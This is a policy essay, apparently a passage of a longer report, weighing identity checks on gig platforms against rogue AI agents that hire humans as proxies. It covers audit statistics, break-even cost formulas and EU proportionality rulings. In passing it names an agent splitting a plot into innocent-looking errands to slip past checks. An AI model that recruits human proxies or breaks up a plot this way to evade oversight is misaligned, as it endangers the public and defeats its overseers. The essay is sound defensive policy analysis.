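Random audits could help, though rare threats are hard to rule out. If auditors examine 10,000 random tasks and find no threat, the true rate could still be as high as about 300 per million. They would have to examine about 300,000 tasks without finding one to be fairly confident that the rate was below 10 per million. Both estimates assume that the auditors would recognise any threat they examined.

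Defenders of a check can avoid much of the uncertainty by counting the ordinary fraud it prevents. If that fraud is worth *B* a year, the break-even probability falls to (*C* − *B*) / (*L* × *r*). In the main example, preventing $500 million of fraud a year would halve the break-even probability from 10% to 5%. Preventing more than $1 billion a year would make the check worthwhile even if rogue agents never hired anyone.

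*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a broader version of this reasoning. In that version, AI can pose an existential risk only because of human weaknesses, and people have other good reasons to reduce these weaknesses, so nobody needs to spend much on scenarios in which AI takes over. The paper notes that the step from those other reasons to this conclusion is open to debate.

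Preventing fraud justifies checks on AI proxies only when the same checks work against both fraud and rogue agents. A rule against bulk account creation would catch both a human fraudster and an agent. But it would miss an agent that split a plot into innocent-looking errands, and a check broad enough to catch those errands would not prevent enough fraud to justify it. The fraud argument therefore supports a few narrow rules well, but not all the checks that some defenders want.

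Critics worry that huge losses multiplied by tiny probabilities can justify anything. In the economic model of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), for example, a society that sets the relevant probabilities of doom at 1% should be willing to pay at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate existential risk from AI entirely. If a check removed only 1% of the risk, and its value fell in proportion, it would be worth about 0.1% of consumption. In a country that consumes $20 trillion a year, that is $20 billion a year, or twenty times the cost of the check in the example.

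A larger loss can justify the same check at an even smaller probability. If someone values humanity's future at $10 quadrillion, a check that removes 1% of the risk is worth its cost when the yearly probability of losing that future is above 0.001%. The same calculation could justify recording every private conversation. Opponents of the check can use it too. Suppose a universal identity system had a 0.001% chance each year of helping a dictator take power permanently, and that this would be equally bad. The expected loss would be $100 billion a year, a hundred times the check's $1 billion benefit at the same probability. This method is not much use for setting policy, because it gives opposite answers depending on which remote disaster people think of first.

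A better reply to the critics is to compare checks with each other. If one check costs $100 million and removes 1% of the risk, while another costs $1 billion and removes 2%, the cheaper one gives five times as much protection per dollar whatever the probability of disaster. People who disagree about the threat could agree on this ranking, but they would still need a rough idea of the probability to decide whether to adopt either check. Mueller and Stewart argue that nobody can evaluate whether a security measure justifies its cost without considering the likelihood.

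Another objection is that the harms fall heavily on poor people while the protection goes to everyone. Defenders can fairly reply that poor people would also suffer in a disaster and that fraud already hurts them, but this does not explain why they should bear more than their share. In the earlier example, compensating 100,000 wrongly suspended workers would add $41 million, or about 4%, to the $1 billion budget. A government that believed the check was worth $1 billion could afford that, and refusing would suggest it was counting on the workers not to complain. Compensation would not reach everyone, though, because people whom a check deters from applying are hard to find.

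Critics also fear that checks will expand and become permanent. Through renewals, FinCEN extended its border reporting order to parts of two more states, though it also raised the threshold. Governments sometimes withdraw such measures, as the FDIC did with its list of risky merchants. An expiry date can make a check easier to end, but FinCEN's orders had expiry dates and were still renewed. Expiry dates would be more effective if officials had to publish what a check had caught and whom it had wrongly affected before they could renew it.

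### The EU test of proportionality

European courts use a settled method to decide whether a security measure restricts rights too much. The measure must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and serve a legitimate public aim. It must then be suitable, meaning that it helps to achieve the aim, and necessary, meaning that a less intrusive measure would not be enough. Finally, it must strike a balance, meaning that the aim is important enough to justify the harm.

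The Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test in November 2022 to registers of companies' beneficial owners, who can be hidden principals, like people who act through AI proxies. According to Zigo's case note on the ruling, *CJEU* (2023), an EU directive that took effect in 2017 required the registers to be open to anyone with a legitimate interest. Another directive, in force from January 2020, opened them to everybody. Its recitals, reproduced in the Court's *WM v Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), say that public access would allow greater scrutiny by the press and civil society and that transparency could be "a powerful deterrent".

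Two Luxembourg companies asked the register to restrict access to their owners' details. Zigo explains that one owner, identified as WM, often travelled to unstable, high-crime countries and feared that publicity would expose him and his family to kidnapping or blackmail. The other company, Sovim, argued that public access violated its owner's rights to privacy and data protection.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Joined Cases C-37/20 and C-601/20* (2022), a press release on the decision, explains why the Court struck down public access. The Court found public access suitable, because transparency makes an environment less likely to attract launderers, but not strictly necessary, since the earlier rule had already let in people with a legitimate interest. The European Commission had argued that a legitimate interest was hard to define, but the Court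 did not accept this as a reason to let everyone in. The Court also found that public access interfered with privacy considerably more than the earlier rule had, and that any extra benefit against laundering did not make up for this.

A reasonable person could have weighed the harm differently. Zigo notes that the Court's adviser, Advocate General Pitruzzella, considered the interference moderate because the basic data listed in the directive were limited and not particularly sensitive. Pitruzzella objected mainly to letting member states publish more than those data, and suggested recording who looked at the register so that owners could learn of misuse.

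Critics thought the ruling would help criminals, and The Irish Times' *ECJ ruling on company ownership branded a ‘setback’ in fight against crime* (2022) reported some of this reaction. Their best argument is that journalists and campaigners often expose corruption that authorities have missed. Luxembourg and the Netherlands were preparing to restrict access to their registers, according to eucrim's *CJEU No Unrestricted Access to Data of Beneficial Owners*. But the Court had said that journalists and civil-society organisations concerned with laundering have a legitimate interest. They can still use the registers once they prove that interest, but a slow procedure could defeat an investigation, so the practical damage depends on how governments apply the ruling.

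The Court reached a similar conclusion in September 2026, after 17 minority shareholders challenged a Latvian law that put shareholders' names, identification numbers and contact addresses online. Anyone could download these details in bulk without giving a name, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-798/24* (2026). Latvia defended the law partly as a way to enforce sanctions. The Court replied that Latvia could limit access to people with a legitimate interest and publish only the details of shareholders on sanctions lists. It also found that publishing minority shareholders' details did not seem to help protect people who do business with a company.

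Neither ruling directly covers checks for AI proxies. Both concern publishing personal data, whereas a platform would normally keep a worker's passport private. The Charter test also applies more to lawmakers than to a platform that chooses its own checks. But if an EU law required platforms to check every gig worker for links to AI agents, it would have to pass that test.

An identity check would probably be suitable. It would stop some AI agents that have no human helper, and that might be enough to meet the test. The Court accepted open registers as suitable without requiring a count of the launderers they had caught, and it accepted passenger screening even though most matches were false.

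Necessity would be much harder to show. A platform could examine the riskiest jobs, or check the customers who post them, before demanding documents from every worker. Lawmakers might object that nobody can define a risky job precisely, but that closely resembles the Commission's complaint about legitimate interest, which the Court rejected. Lawmakers would have a stronger argument if they could show that agents regularly got past the narrower check.

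The break-even formula gives no answer when the probability is unknown. At the balance stage, however, lawmakers who could not estimate how many AI proxies a universal check would find might lose, because the Court expected open registers to bring extra benefits in return for their extra intrusion. A confirmed case of a rogue AI agent hiring people for an attack would help lawmakers considerably, because the Court accepts that fighting terrorism and serious crime can justify even serious intrusions.

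Automated task screening would have to meet further conditions if judges followed the passenger-data ruling, and Verfassungsblog lists several. The criteria must not discriminate even indirectly, for example by using an address as a stand-in for ethnicity. They must account for evidence of innocence, and authorities must review them regularly. People must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court. The ruling also forbids systems that change their own criteria without human review, although lawyers disagree about how far this ban extends. Fixed keyword rules would easily comply, while a system that kept updating itself from past decisions might not.

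Lawmakers could gather some of the missing evidence before requiring any check. A platform could run a screen for six months without blocking anything, then publish how many flags human reviewers confirmed. The software would still scan people's listings, but nobody would lose a job or an account because of a false positive.
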